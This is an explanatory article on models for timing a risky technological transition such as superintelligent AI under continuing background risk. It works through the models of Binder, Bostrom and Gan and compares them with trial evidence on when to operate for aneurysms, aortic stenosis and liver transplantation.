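# When to undergo a dangerous technological transition: timing models under continuing background risk

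## What a timing model decides

A dangerous technological transition is a step that is hard to reverse and might end in catastrophe. If it goes well, it removes existing dangers or makes people's lives much better. Preparation usually makes the step safer, but the existing dangers continue in the meantime. A timing model is a calculation that weighs the added safety from waiting against the risk from those dangers, date by date, to find when the step should happen.

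Philosophers and economists have built most of the recent models around superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. The same reasoning applies to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a very large scale. A successful project might permanently reduce the danger from climate change, while a botched one could itself be a catastrophe. More years of research would make a botched project less likely, but the climate would keep changing during those years. The reasoning also applies to some biological research. A new capability might permanently protect people from pandemics but make a disastrous one more likely for a short period after its development.

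We can undertake the transition ("cross") now, later, or never. Even if crossing now is better than never crossing, now may not be the right time, since crossing in ten years might be better than both. Similarly, showing that it would be reckless to cross now doesn't show that we should never cross.

### Hazard rates, states and steps

The danger of waiting depends on how long the wait lasts, so the models describe background danger as a rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) converts this rate into a probability. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

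The answer is a little under 12% because the April hazard applies only if there was no catastrophe in March or earlier. The difference hardly matters when the hazard is small, but a large hazard gives nonsense if it isn't converted to a probability. In Gan's scenario of AI development at full speed, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month by the end, and a month at that rate means a probability of about 70%, not 120%. The conversion also works in reverse, so a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

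When a hazard is constant, the average time until the event is one divided by the hazard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, which gives a hazard from ordinary mortality of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, a person has about a 22% chance of dying during a ten-year wait. Real mortality rises steeply with age, so a constant rate is a simplification.

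Danger that builds up with time in this way is a state risk. It comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows the longer people stay in that condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as its example. If nobody can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Other things equal, this is a reason to leave the exposed condition sooner.

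A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. The danger arises when the move begins, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. There is therefore no presumption for or against postponing a step, and the choice depends on how the extra time would change the odds. The transition risk, p, is the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe if people undertake it at a given date.

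State risk is measured per year and transition risk is a one-time probability, so comparing them requires specifying a length of time. If the transition risk is 5% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, going through the transition once reduces the chance of survival as much as about 51 years of waiting. This does not make the transition "fifty times as dangerous as doing nothing", because the danger of doing nothing depends on how long it continues.

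A technology can carry both state hazard and step hazard, and Gan treats advanced AI this way. An AI model already in use adds state hazard every month it runs, and training a stronger one adds step hazard according to how much capability it gains. Slowing development spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the systems already running stay dangerous. Models with a single crossing date leave out this combination of hazards. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment when anybody "launches" superintelligence, but he uses a discrete launch because it makes the structure easier to see.

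### Why standing still is not safe

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, which he considers a better analogy than Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of a fatal cardiac event each day, and this risk accumulates. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon might become available later, if the patient lives that long. Unlike a roulette player, who is safe after putting the gun down, the patient still has heart disease after refusing surgery.

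For people alive today, the background danger is mostly ordinary mortality, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. For humanity as a whole, it is existential risk, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that humanity has always faced natural risks such as asteroids, and that with the atomic bomb the risks people pose to themselves became greater than the natural ones. He compares the present period to a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, and explicitly rejects the image of a cliff edge from which it could simply step back.

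In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a related objection to economic models in which stopping technological progress is perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, further progress can also reduce risk, by bringing protective technologies sooner or by making societies rich enough to want to pay more for safety. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that faster progress shortens the time people spend at each level of technology, and so how long they face its dangers.

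All of this seems right to a first approximation, but it does not settle the date. In a made-up case, the background hazard is 1% a year, a successful crossing removes it, and all that matters is whether humanity survives for good. Crossing today carries a 20% risk. In one version, five years of preparation would cut that to 10%, and fifteen more years would cut it only to 8%. In the other, preparation would not reduce the risk at all. The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the crossing.

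| Crossing date | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance if preparation works | Overall chance if preparation achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| In 5 years | 95% | 86% | 76% |
| In 20 years | 82% | 75% | 65% |
| Never | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

The status quo is equally unsafe in both versions of the model. If preparation works, waiting five years is better than making the transition now, but waiting twenty years is worse than either. If preparation doesn't work, every year of delay makes things worse.

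So one can accept that the baseline is dangerous and still favour delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this case with rough numbers. Its starting guess is that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. It compares this reduction with Ord's estimate that all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. If natural risks were the only other danger, a year of waiting would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Nuclear war and climate change, at about 1 in 1,000 per century each, would raise the added risk to roughly 0.002% a year, still only about 1/500 of the reduction.

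Nobody has measured that one percentage point, and the paper calls the estimate very uncertain, but a gap of 500 leaves a lot of room for error. Danger from other technologies that have yet to arrive, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, could close the gap, and the paper treats this danger as the strongest argument for hurrying. These technologies are hard to model because they are also step risks. A constant background hazard can represent them only crudely, as an average over transitions whose dates nobody knows.

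### What goes into a model

Every timing model needs four quantities, whether or not its builder spells them all out.

One is the background hazard, which is m0 until the transition succeeds and a lower value, m1, afterward. The difference between the two is the protection that success provides. If a transition left the background hazard unchanged, the only reason to undertake it would be to make life better.

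The preparation curve, p(t), gives the transition risk for each possible crossing date. Its slope matters as well as its height. A very high transition risk is no reason to wait if waiting will not reduce it, though it may be a reason never to cross.

The modeller also has to decide how to value what comes after success. If only survival matters, the modeller can score success as one and catastrophe as zero, as in the table above. Bostrom counts years of life instead. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also allows for those years to be better than present ones.

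Finally, a timing model must include a rule for weighing people and times. Here, a person-affecting standard counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal standard also counts the interests of people who may exist later. The rule must also specify whether a benefit counts for less merely because it arrives later.

The weighing rule has to be chosen before the model is run, because it determines which background hazard the model uses. Suppose the transition risk is 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. If the background hazard is natural extinction, at 0.0001% a year, waiting is clearly better. If it is the death rate of existing people, at 2.5% a year, waiting a year lowers a person's chance of surviving through the transition by about 1.25 percentage points, while the safer transition raises it by only about one. Going ahead is then better than waiting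 a year, even though the assumptions about the technology are the same.

For each possible crossing date, a timing model multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance of crossing safely and the value of what follows, then adds the value of life in the meantime. The optimal date is the one with the highest total.

Never crossing is the limit of this calculation as the crossing date is pushed back indefinitely, and how it compares with crossing depends on which outcomes have value. If only permanent survival has value and the background hazard stays above some positive level forever, never crossing has no chance of achieving it, so any crossing with some chance of success is better. If the years before the crossing also have value, never crossing can be the best option. In Bostrom's calculations, this happens when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost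 nothing.

### Where the models came from

Bostrom says his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* showed that, on an impersonal standard, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. The EA Forum entry credits his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state and step risk, but notes that some mentions of it are older. In 2021 Binder combined the two kinds of risk in a minimal timing model, setting accumulating background danger against the one-off danger of deploying superintelligence. In 2024 the economist Jones approached the problem through growth theory. His planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the answer is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

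Most earlier work took the impersonal standard, but Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the person-affecting one. He had planned to cover both, but says in the forum version that he left the impersonal analysis for future work, "which might never get done". The paper has been contentious. Haggstrom reads it as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances, whereas Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

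Gan, also in 2026, considers a regulator who wants to promise both a cap on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a limit on how late any stage of AI development may arrive. The regulator must commit to a rule before knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan's condition for when a month's pause is worthwhile is the trade-off that Binder and Bostrom describe, except that the productivity of the research is unknown.

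## Setting up and solving the basic model

### The now-or-never test

Bostrom starts with the simplest version of the problem, a choice between making the transition immediately and never making it. His figures are 40 remaining years without a transition, 1,400 after a successful one and none after a failed one. If the transition fails with probability p, making it immediately gives an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

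The test can also allow for a change in the quality of life. Let q0 be the value of a year of life before the transition and q1 the value of a year after it. Crossing now beats never crossing if

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the transition is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if a successful transition raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be much lower, at 33%, or 67% if life afterward were also twice as good.

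The 97% depends on the 1,400 years, which Bostrom says he picked "somewhat arbitrarily". In replies to comments on the forum version, he explains that he wanted to show that life expectancy can go up even when the risk is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply otherwise. He also says the test does not make a 97% risk acceptable. The test leaves out who gets the extra years, and it assumes that people value the thousandth extra year as much as the first.

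The test also doesn't show when to cross. Suppose the risk today is 50%. Crossing now gives an average of 700 years, which is far better than 40. But if preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting about nine years raises the average to 910. The speed of preparation doesn't appear in the break-even formula, so the break-even risk would be 97% whether next year's research would make the transition perfectly safe or achieve nothing.

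### Binder's rule

Binder's model puts the speed of preparation in. It counts only whether humanity gets through to a permanently good state, so the years before the crossing have no value of their own. With a constant background hazard, the chance of lasting until date t is e^(−m0·t), and multiplying it by the chance of crossing safely gives the overall chance of success:

e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))

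To find the best date, consider what a slightly longer wait does to each factor. The chance of surviving the wait shrinks at the proportional rate m0. The chance of crossing safely grows at the proportional rate −p′/(1 − p), where p′ is the slope of the preparation curve and is negative while the risk is falling. The product goes up as long as the growth outpaces the shrinkage, so we should wait while

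−p′ / (1 − p) > m0

and cross when the two sides are equal.

The left side divides by the chance of success, 1 − p, so the same reduction in risk is worth more when the transition is more dangerous. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of success, which justifies a wait of up to 28 years at a background hazard of 2.5% a year. Cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the chance of success only from 98% to 99%, which justifies a wait of about five months.

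Whatever the preparation curve looks like, the best wait is never longer than −ln(1 − p0)/m0 years. Even if preparation eventually made the crossing perfectly safe, the chance of surviving a longer wait would be lower than the chance of success today. With a starting risk of 50%, the limit is 28 years if the background hazard is 2.5% a year and almost 700 years if it is 0.1%.

The rule compares crossing today with crossing slightly later, so it can miss a better date further off. If researchers expect a breakthrough in ten years, waiting may be right even though this year's progress doesn't justify it. That problem can't arise with the curve that Binder and Bostrom both use.

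### From a rule to a date

On that curve, preparation removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the fraction is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after a year and to 40.5% after two. In continuous form,

p(t) = p0 × e^(−r·t), where r = −ln(1 − g)

and g is the yearly fraction. For g = 10%, the preparation rate r is about 0.105. Real safety work may not progress this smoothly, and other curves can give quite different dates, but this one makes the problem easy to solve.

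The risk falls at the rate r × p, so Binder's rule becomes: wait while r × p/(1 − p) is greater than m0. Rearranging gives the stopping threshold:

p* = m0 / (m0 + r)

We should wait while the transition risk is above p* and make the transition when the risk falls to p*. Because the risk always falls along this curve, it reaches p* only once, and there is no better date later.

In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and preparation cuts the transition risk by 10% a year. The threshold is then about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 38 years to reach the threshold. Humanity has roughly a 4% chance of succumbing to something else in the meantime, but waiting raises its overall chance of success from 50% to about 95%.

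The starting risk affects how long we have to wait, but not the threshold at which we should cross. The threshold depends on how large the background hazard is compared with the preparation rate. If we keep the preparation rate at 10% and raise the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. Binder points out that a government afraid for its own survival could therefore be willing to cross at a risk much too high for humanity as a whole.

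### Counting years of life

Because Bostrom counts years of life, the years before the crossing have some value too. If the crossing happens at date t, a person's expected remaining years are

(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the crossing. The second is the chance of being alive at the crossing, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

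When the transition risk is 50% and preparation cuts it by 10% a year, the risk is falling at a rate of about 5.3 percentage points a year. At 1,400 years of life per success, each year of waiting adds about 74 expected years, plus a year of ordinary life. But a person also has a 2.5% chance each year of dying before the transition and missing a 50% chance of 1,400 years, which is an expected loss of about 17.5 years. The gain is more than four times the loss, so making the transition now would be premature.

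As the risk falls, the balance shifts from both directions. There is less risk left for preparation to remove, so a year of it achieves less. And the crossing becomes a better prospect, so dying before it costs more. The gain and the loss are equal when

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and r = 0.105, the threshold is about 18.6%. A year of waiting then gains about 28.5 expected years and loses the same amount. The time needed to get there is

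t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*)

which is about 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%. If the starting risk is already at or below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

The same formulas give the value of crossing on other dates:

| Crossing date | Transition risk at that date | Chance of living until then | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| In 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 |
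| In 9.4 years (the best date) | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| In 15 years | 10% | 69% | 876 |
| In 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| In 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

The peak is quite flat, so making the transition about five years too early or too late reduces the expected years by only around 4%. Waiting thirty years is worse than going ahead immediately, even though the transition has become very safe by then. Almost all of the value comes from life after the transition, and on the best date the years before it contribute only about 8 of the 910 expected years.

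If the true starting risk is twice the estimate used for p0, the best wait is ln(2)/r years longer. That is about 6.6 years when preparation removes 10% of the risk a year and exactly one year when it removes half. At the 10% rate, if the true risk today were 99% instead of 50%, the best wait would be about 16 years instead of 9.4.

Redoing the calculation each year won't postpone the transition forever, as long as preparation has been working. One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper raises what he calls an "infinite regress" problem. If the calculation says to wait three years, people with the same life expectancy who repeat it next year might also find that they should wait three years, and so on. Their threshold will be the same, but the transition risk will be a year closer to reaching it. In the example above, people who redo the calculation after one year will find that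 8.4 years remain. The date would keep receding only if the risk stayed at 50% each year and people went on expecting progress that never came.

### The general formula

Bostrom's fuller version adds quality of life and a rate of pure time preference, ρ, at which a benefit loses weight for each year it is delayed. Three abbreviations keep the formula short:

- B = m0 + ρ. This is the rate at which waiting reduces the value of a future benefit, because people may die first or simply care less about later benefits.
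- A = q0/(m0 + ρ). This is the value of carrying on with present life and never crossing.
- C = q1/(m1 + ρ). This is the value of life from the moment of a successful crossing.

The value of crossing at date t is then

A × (1 − e^(−B·t)) + C × e^(−B·t) × (1 − p(t))

A slightly longer wait raises this total if C × (B + r) × p is greater than B × (C − A), and lowers it if it is smaller. Setting them equal gives

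p* = [B / (B + r)] × (1 − A/C)

The wait is again (1/r) × ln(p0/p*).

The threshold is the product of two factors. The first, 1 − A/C, is the break-even risk from the now-or-never test, with discounting included. It depends on how much better a successful transition is than the status quo. The second, B/(B + r), adjusts for the option to wait, and it gets smaller as preparation gets faster. In the worked case, the break-even risk is 97.1% and the adjustment is 19.2%, so the threshold is 18.6%. If there is no preparation, r is zero and the adjustment is one, so the threshold equals the now-or-never break-even risk.

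Binder's rule is the special case with no discounting and unlimited value from success. If life after success is valuable enough, A/C is practically zero, and with ρ = 0 the formula reduces to m0/(m0 + r).

An unlimited prize doesn't by itself justify crossing immediately. With a 50% risk and 10% preparation, going from 1,400 years of life to an unlimited lifespan raises the threshold in the basic model from 18.6% to 19.2% and shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. The prize can be lost by dying before the crossing or by crossing too dangerously. Once the prize is far larger than everything else, making it larger increases both losses equally, so the date hardly moves. Another commenter on Bostrom's post complains that if Bostrom had assumed a million or a billion years of life, the answer would have been to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replies that this isn't true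 of his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns, but it isn't true of the basic model either.

When success offers a smaller gain, it makes sense to wait longer. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 6.4% and the best wait would be more than 19 years, because people would have less to gain relative to what they risked.

### Why middling progress gives the longest wait

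Slower preparation means we should wait longer in some cases but not others. The table below keeps the starting risk at 50% and uses Bostrom's hazards, with no discounting or change in quality of life.

| Yearly fall in transition risk (g) | Stopping threshold | Best wait | Transition risk at crossing | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 50% | 700 |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
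| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1,330 |

At 1% a year, preparation is too slow to be worth waiting for. The threshold is 69%, and today's risk is already below it.

Faster preparation lowers the risk threshold for going ahead, because each further reduction in risk requires less time exposed to background risk. It also gets us to any given level of risk sooner. When preparation is only just fast enough to be worth waiting for, the first effect is stronger, so faster preparation means a longer wait. At higher rates the second effect is stronger, and the wait gets shorter. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. As preparation speeds up from 10% to 90% a year, the preparation rate r rises about 22-fold, but the logarithm of the required reduction in risk rises only about fourfold.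 The wait therefore falls from 9.4 years to 1.7, even though the threshold drops from 19% to 1%. The longest wait is about 9.6 years, at a preparation rate of roughly 7.6% a year.

The wait can be short for two very different reasons. If preparation reduces the transition risk by 1% a year, people make the transition now because preparation is nearly useless, and they face a 50% chance of catastrophe. If it reduces the risk by 90% a year, they make the transition in under two years because preparation has already removed most of the risk. Anyone who argues for an early date has to say which of these situations we are in.

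The commenter who worked out the 5% case finds it disturbing that people would cross with a 32% chance of catastrophe when they could have waited several decades for the risk to fall to almost nothing. The arithmetic is right, given Bostrom's assumptions. Getting the risk down to 1% at that pace would take 76 years, by which time about 85% of the people alive today would have died. Waiting that long would reduce expected remaining life from 774 years to about 240. But the result depends heavily on measuring the background danger by ordinary mortality. If we use Binder's 0.1% a year and count only humanity's survival, the threshold at the same 5% rate of preparation is about 2% and the best wait is about 64 years.

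### Crossing at once and never crossing

Crossing at once is best whenever today's risk is already at or below the threshold. The lower the starting risk, the faster preparation has to be to justify any delay:

| Starting risk | Slowest yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 91% |

Preparation has little benefit when the risk is already small. Even eliminating a 1% risk raises the chance of success by only about 1%, and five months of ordinary mortality cancel that gain. A short delay can still be worthwhile if preparation reduces the risk quickly enough. In Bostrom's most extreme case, where preparation removes 99% of the risk each year, a starting risk of 1% justifies a delay of 1.7 months.

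Never crossing is best only under much narrower conditions. Suppose the risk is 99% and preparation can't reduce it. Crossing then gives an average of 14 years, compared with 40 from not crossing, and waiting won't improve the odds, so people should never cross. The same is true for any fixed risk above the break-even point of 97.1%.

But even very slow, steady progress changes this. If preparation removes just 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, a 99% risk reaches its threshold of 93.4% after 58 years. Crossing then is better than never crossing, although fewer than a quarter of the people alive today would live to see it and more than nine in ten such crossings would end in catastrophe. Expected remaining life is about 52 years, about 12 years more than with never crossing. This strange result depends on assuming that the risk keeps falling forever. If the risk levelled off above 97.1%,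 never crossing would again be best.

When the starting risk is above the 97.1% break-even point, slower progress always means a longer wait. With a 99% risk, the wait is about 16 years if preparation removes 10% of the risk a year, 35.5 years if it removes 1%, and 58 years if it removes 0.1%. It grows without limit as progress approaches zero. Below the break-even point, the wait eventually gets shorter again as progress slows, because taking the risk becomes better than spending a lifetime waiting for small improvements. With a 95% risk, the wait is 31.4 years at 1% a year but only 16.9 years at 0.1%. Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years rather than 31.4, which seems to be a misprint, since it repeats the figure for an 80% risk. The commenter who recalculated the table also got 31.4 years.

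## Risky surgery, where the hazards have been measured

Binder and Bostrom had to assume the hazards in their model, because nobody has been through the transition it describes. Surgeons face a similar choice about timing, but for diseases that thousands of people have had, and they have run randomized trials that compare operating now with waiting. The trials show that an untreated disease isn't always a reason to hurry. Bostrom's heart patient can expect to live only several more months without the operation, but most patients in these trials could expect years.

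### Small aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery where it runs through the belly. It often causes no symptoms, but a rupture usually kills. A surgeon can repair the artery before it ruptures, though some patients die from the operation. In the 1990s, researchers in Britain and the United States tested whether people with small aneurysms live longer if they have the repair immediately.

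For the American trial, ADAM, doctors screened 126,196 people and enrolled 1,136, nearly all of them men, with aneurysms 4.0 to 5.4 cm across. They assigned 569 to immediate open surgery and 567 to a scan every six months. Patients under surveillance had surgery only if the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm, grew quickly or caused symptoms.

*Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Lederle, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) reported operative mortality of 2.7% in the immediate-surgery group. In the surveillance group, 11 aneurysms ruptured, a rate of 0.6% a year, and seven of those patients died. Over an average of 4.9 years, the risk of death was 21% higher with immediate surgery, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% lower to 54% higher. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from early surgery very unlikely, but a small benefit remains possible.

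The UK Small Aneurysm Trial had similar results in 1,090 patients aged 60 to 76, although surgery was more dangerous there. According to *Final 12-year follow-up of surgery versus surveillance*, 5.0% of the early-surgery group died within 30 days of a planned operation, compared with 6.3% of the surveillance patients who had one later. After 12 years, 63.9% of the early-surgery group and 67.3% of the surveillance group had died, a difference that could easily be chance. A follow-up at about eight years had shown a modest survival benefit from early surgery. But Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, notes that more of the early-surgery patients had quit smoking, which the investigators thought might explain the benefit.

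Waiting usually meant having surgery later. By the end of ADAM, 62% of the surveillance group had had a repair, and in the UK trial three-quarters of that group eventually had one. The trials therefore compare earlier surgery with later surgery, and provide little evidence about never operating.

ADAM's main endpoint was death from any cause, which suits a timing decision because it treats deaths from surgery and deaths from waiting alike. The investigators also counted deaths related to the aneurysm, which came to 3.0% with immediate surgery and 2.6% with surveillance. The American College of Cardiology's *Aneurysm Detection and Management Veterans Affairs Cooperative Study* (2010) explains that this count included every death within 30 days of a repair. Counting only ruptures would have unfairly favored early surgery by leaving out the deaths it caused.

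### Why wait for an operation that isn't getting safer?

In Binder's model, waiting makes sense only if preparation is reducing the transition risk. Waiting did the aneurysm patients little or no harm, even though they could expect no such reduction, since surgery was no safer for the UK patients who had it later.

One reason the results were so close is that surgery removes only a small part of the danger these patients face. In ADAM, ruptures killed about 0.4% of the surveillance group a year. In the UK trial, patients died from all causes at an average rate of about 9% a year. Removing 0.4 of those 9 percentage points would raise life expectancy by about 4%, so by the now-or-never test, an operative risk of about 4% would cancel the gain. The operative risks in the two trials were 2.7% and 5.0%, on either side of this figure. The calculation is rough because it mixes two groups of patients,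 but it suggests why neither trial found a clear advantage. Bostrom's break-even risk is much higher, at 97%, because he assumes that success would remove 97% of a person's mortality hazard.

The other reason is that the hazard starts low and rises as the aneurysm grows:

| Diameter of aneurysm | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|
| Below 5.5 cm (men) | 0.3–0.8% |
| 5.5 to 6.0 cm | 3.5% |
| 6.1 to 7.0 cm | 4.1% |
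| Above 7.0 cm | 6.3% |

The top row comes from *Atherosclerotic Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms on Computed Tomography Angiography*. The others come from *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms*, which cites pooled data on 1,514 patients who were too unwell for surgery. Fewer than a third of those whose aneurysms ruptured were offered an emergency repair, and 58% of those who had the repair died. If nobody survived without surgery, nearly nine in ten ruptures were fatal.

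On these numbers, an operation with a 2.7% risk of death is about as dangerous as seven years with a small aneurysm, or one year with an aneurysm just over 5.5 cm. A patient who delays surgery while the aneurysm is small lives those years at little risk, and may die of something else without ever needing the operation.

Under current European and American guidelines, surgeons consider repair above 5.5 cm in men and 5.0 cm in women. The two trials show that waiting until 5.5 cm is reasonable, but they didn't test waiting longer, because surveillance patients were due for surgery at that size. *The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* therefore seems to overstate their findings when it credits them with identifying the exact size at which the risk of rupture overtakes the risk of surgery. Evidence from the UK screening programme favours a threshold of 6.0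 cm on some scans. A 4.2 cm aneurysm in a woman ruptures about as often as a 5.5 cm one in a man, which suggests operating on women at 4.5 cm, but women are also more likely to die from the repair.

A safer operation did not change the case for waiting. In endovascular repair, the surgeon passes a graft through a blood vessel instead of opening the abdomen, and fewer patients die than in open surgery. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 728 patients with aneurysms of 4 to 5 cm had either this procedure or surveillance. After an average of 20 months, each group had two patients with a rupture or an aneurysm-related death. Ruptures were so rare that even a very safe operation could bring almost no benefit, and patients who waited could still have it later.

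### Early valve replacement

The case for waiting looks weaker in severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors have traditionally replaced the valve when symptoms appear. But *Early aortic valve intervention in asymptomatic severe aortic stenosis* reports that over 30% of patients without symptoms develop them within a year of diagnosis, and that scarring of the heart muscle can begin before symptoms do and may never heal. If so, waiting reduces the benefit of a successful operation. The basic timing model leaves out this loss because it assumes that success is worth the same to a survivor whenever it comes.

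The procedure has also become safer. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement, or TAVR, a doctor threads a new valve to the heart through an artery. The EARLY TAVR trial assigned 901 patients without symptoms, whose average age was 76, to immediate TAVR or surveillance. Within 30 days of the procedure, 0.9% of patients died. *A Contemporary Approach to the Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that over a median of 3.8 years, 26.8% of the early group had a primary endpoint event, compared with 45.3% of the surveillance group.

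That is a big difference, but the primary endpoint combined death, stroke and unplanned hospital admission for heart or circulatory problems, and the benefit came mainly from fewer admissions. The way the investigators counted admissions is also a problem. Valve replacement counted as treatment in the early group, but *Early Intervention vs Conservative Management in Severe Asymptomatic Aortic Stenosis* explains that it counted as an unplanned admission if a surveillance patient had it within six months of joining the trial. The rule for surveillance patients applied to 105 people, about half of the roughly 202 in that group who had a primary event.

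This rule has some merit, since a patient who needs a new valve so soon has probably got worse. But it partly counts the end of waiting as a harm of waiting. We can't subtract the 105 patients, because some of them may have had another event. *Age and Procedural Timing for Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* describes the investigators' alternative endpoint, which leaves out the early conversions but adds valve replacements for advanced or acute symptoms.

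Eventually, 87% of the surveillance group had the valve replaced, after a median of 11 months. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation and Replacement* notes that it is unclear how much of this was due to the disease and how much to patients knowing they had a potentially lethal heart condition. Patients who know that a doctor is watching for breathlessness may be quicker to report it.

EVOLVED, a smaller trial, was less favourable to early treatment. It enrolled 224 patients without symptoms whose scans showed scarring of the heart muscle. About three-quarters of the early group's procedures were open surgery and the rest were TAVR. The primary endpoint, death or an unplanned admission related to the valve disease, occurred in 18% of the early group and 23% of the surveillance group. A difference that small could be due to chance in a trial of this size. Early treatment did reduce unplanned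 admissions, according to *Myocardial remodeling in valvular heart disease*.

The safety of TAVR can't fully explain the results favouring early treatment, because two small trials of open surgery, RECOVERY and AVATAR, also favoured it. *Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that in AVATAR, which had 157 patients, 23% of the early group died or had a major cardiac event or stroke, compared with 46.8% of the surveillance group. The early group also had fewer deaths. A larger trial of early surgery, EASY AS, is under way.

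I think these trials are good evidence that early replacement reduces hospital admissions and weaker evidence that it reduces deaths. Whether to wait therefore depends partly on how much a patient minds being admitted compared with a small risk of dying from the procedure. A composite endpoint obscures this trade-off because it counts an admission and a death equally.

### A stopping model for liver transplants

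Each of these trials compares two rules that the investigators chose in advance, whereas a stopping model searches for the best rule. *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation* (Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues, 2004) presents such a model for patients who have a living donor ready to give part of a liver. These patients don't have to wait for an organ, so the only question is when to operate.

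The model describes the patient's health by a state, h, which runs from healthiest to sickest, followed by death. Alagoz and colleagues use the MELD score, a number from 6 to 40 based on blood tests, with 40 the sickest. Each day, the patient either has the transplant or waits.

A patient who waits gets one more day of life and then stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend on today's state. A patient who has the transplant leaves the waiting process and receives a reward equal to the expected number of days of life from then on. The reward accounts for the risk of dying in surgery and of needing another transplant, and it gets smaller as the patient gets sicker.

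The best achievable total from state h is

V(h) = max{ r(h, T), r(h, W) + λ × Σ P(h′|h) × V(h′) }

Here r(h, T) is the reward from a transplant now, and r(h, W) is the day gained by waiting. P(h′|h) is the probability of being in state h′ tomorrow, and λ is a discount factor just below one. The sum is the average value of tomorrow's state, assuming the patient makes the best choice from then on.

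A made-up example with yearly decisions and no discounting shows how this works. A mildly ill patient can expect to live 12 years after a transplant, and a seriously ill patient can expect 11. Each year, a seriously ill patient who waits has a 20% chance of dying. Waiting one year and then having the transplant gives 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.8 years on average, which is less than 11, so the seriously ill patient should have the transplant now.

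A mildly ill patient who waits has an 85% chance of staying mildly ill, a 10% chance of becoming seriously ill and a 5% chance of dying. If the patient waits while the illness stays mild, the value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.85V + 0.10 × 11, which gives 14 years, compared with 12 years from an immediate transplant. The best rule is to wait while the illness is mild and operate when it becomes serious.

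Alagoz and colleagues call a rule of this kind a control-limit policy: wait below a certain level of sickness and operate at or above it. They prove that such a policy is best if, roughly, sicker patients are more likely to get even sicker and the value of waiting falls faster with sickness than the value of a transplant. None of their 840 test cases strictly met these conditions, but a control-limit policy was best in every one.

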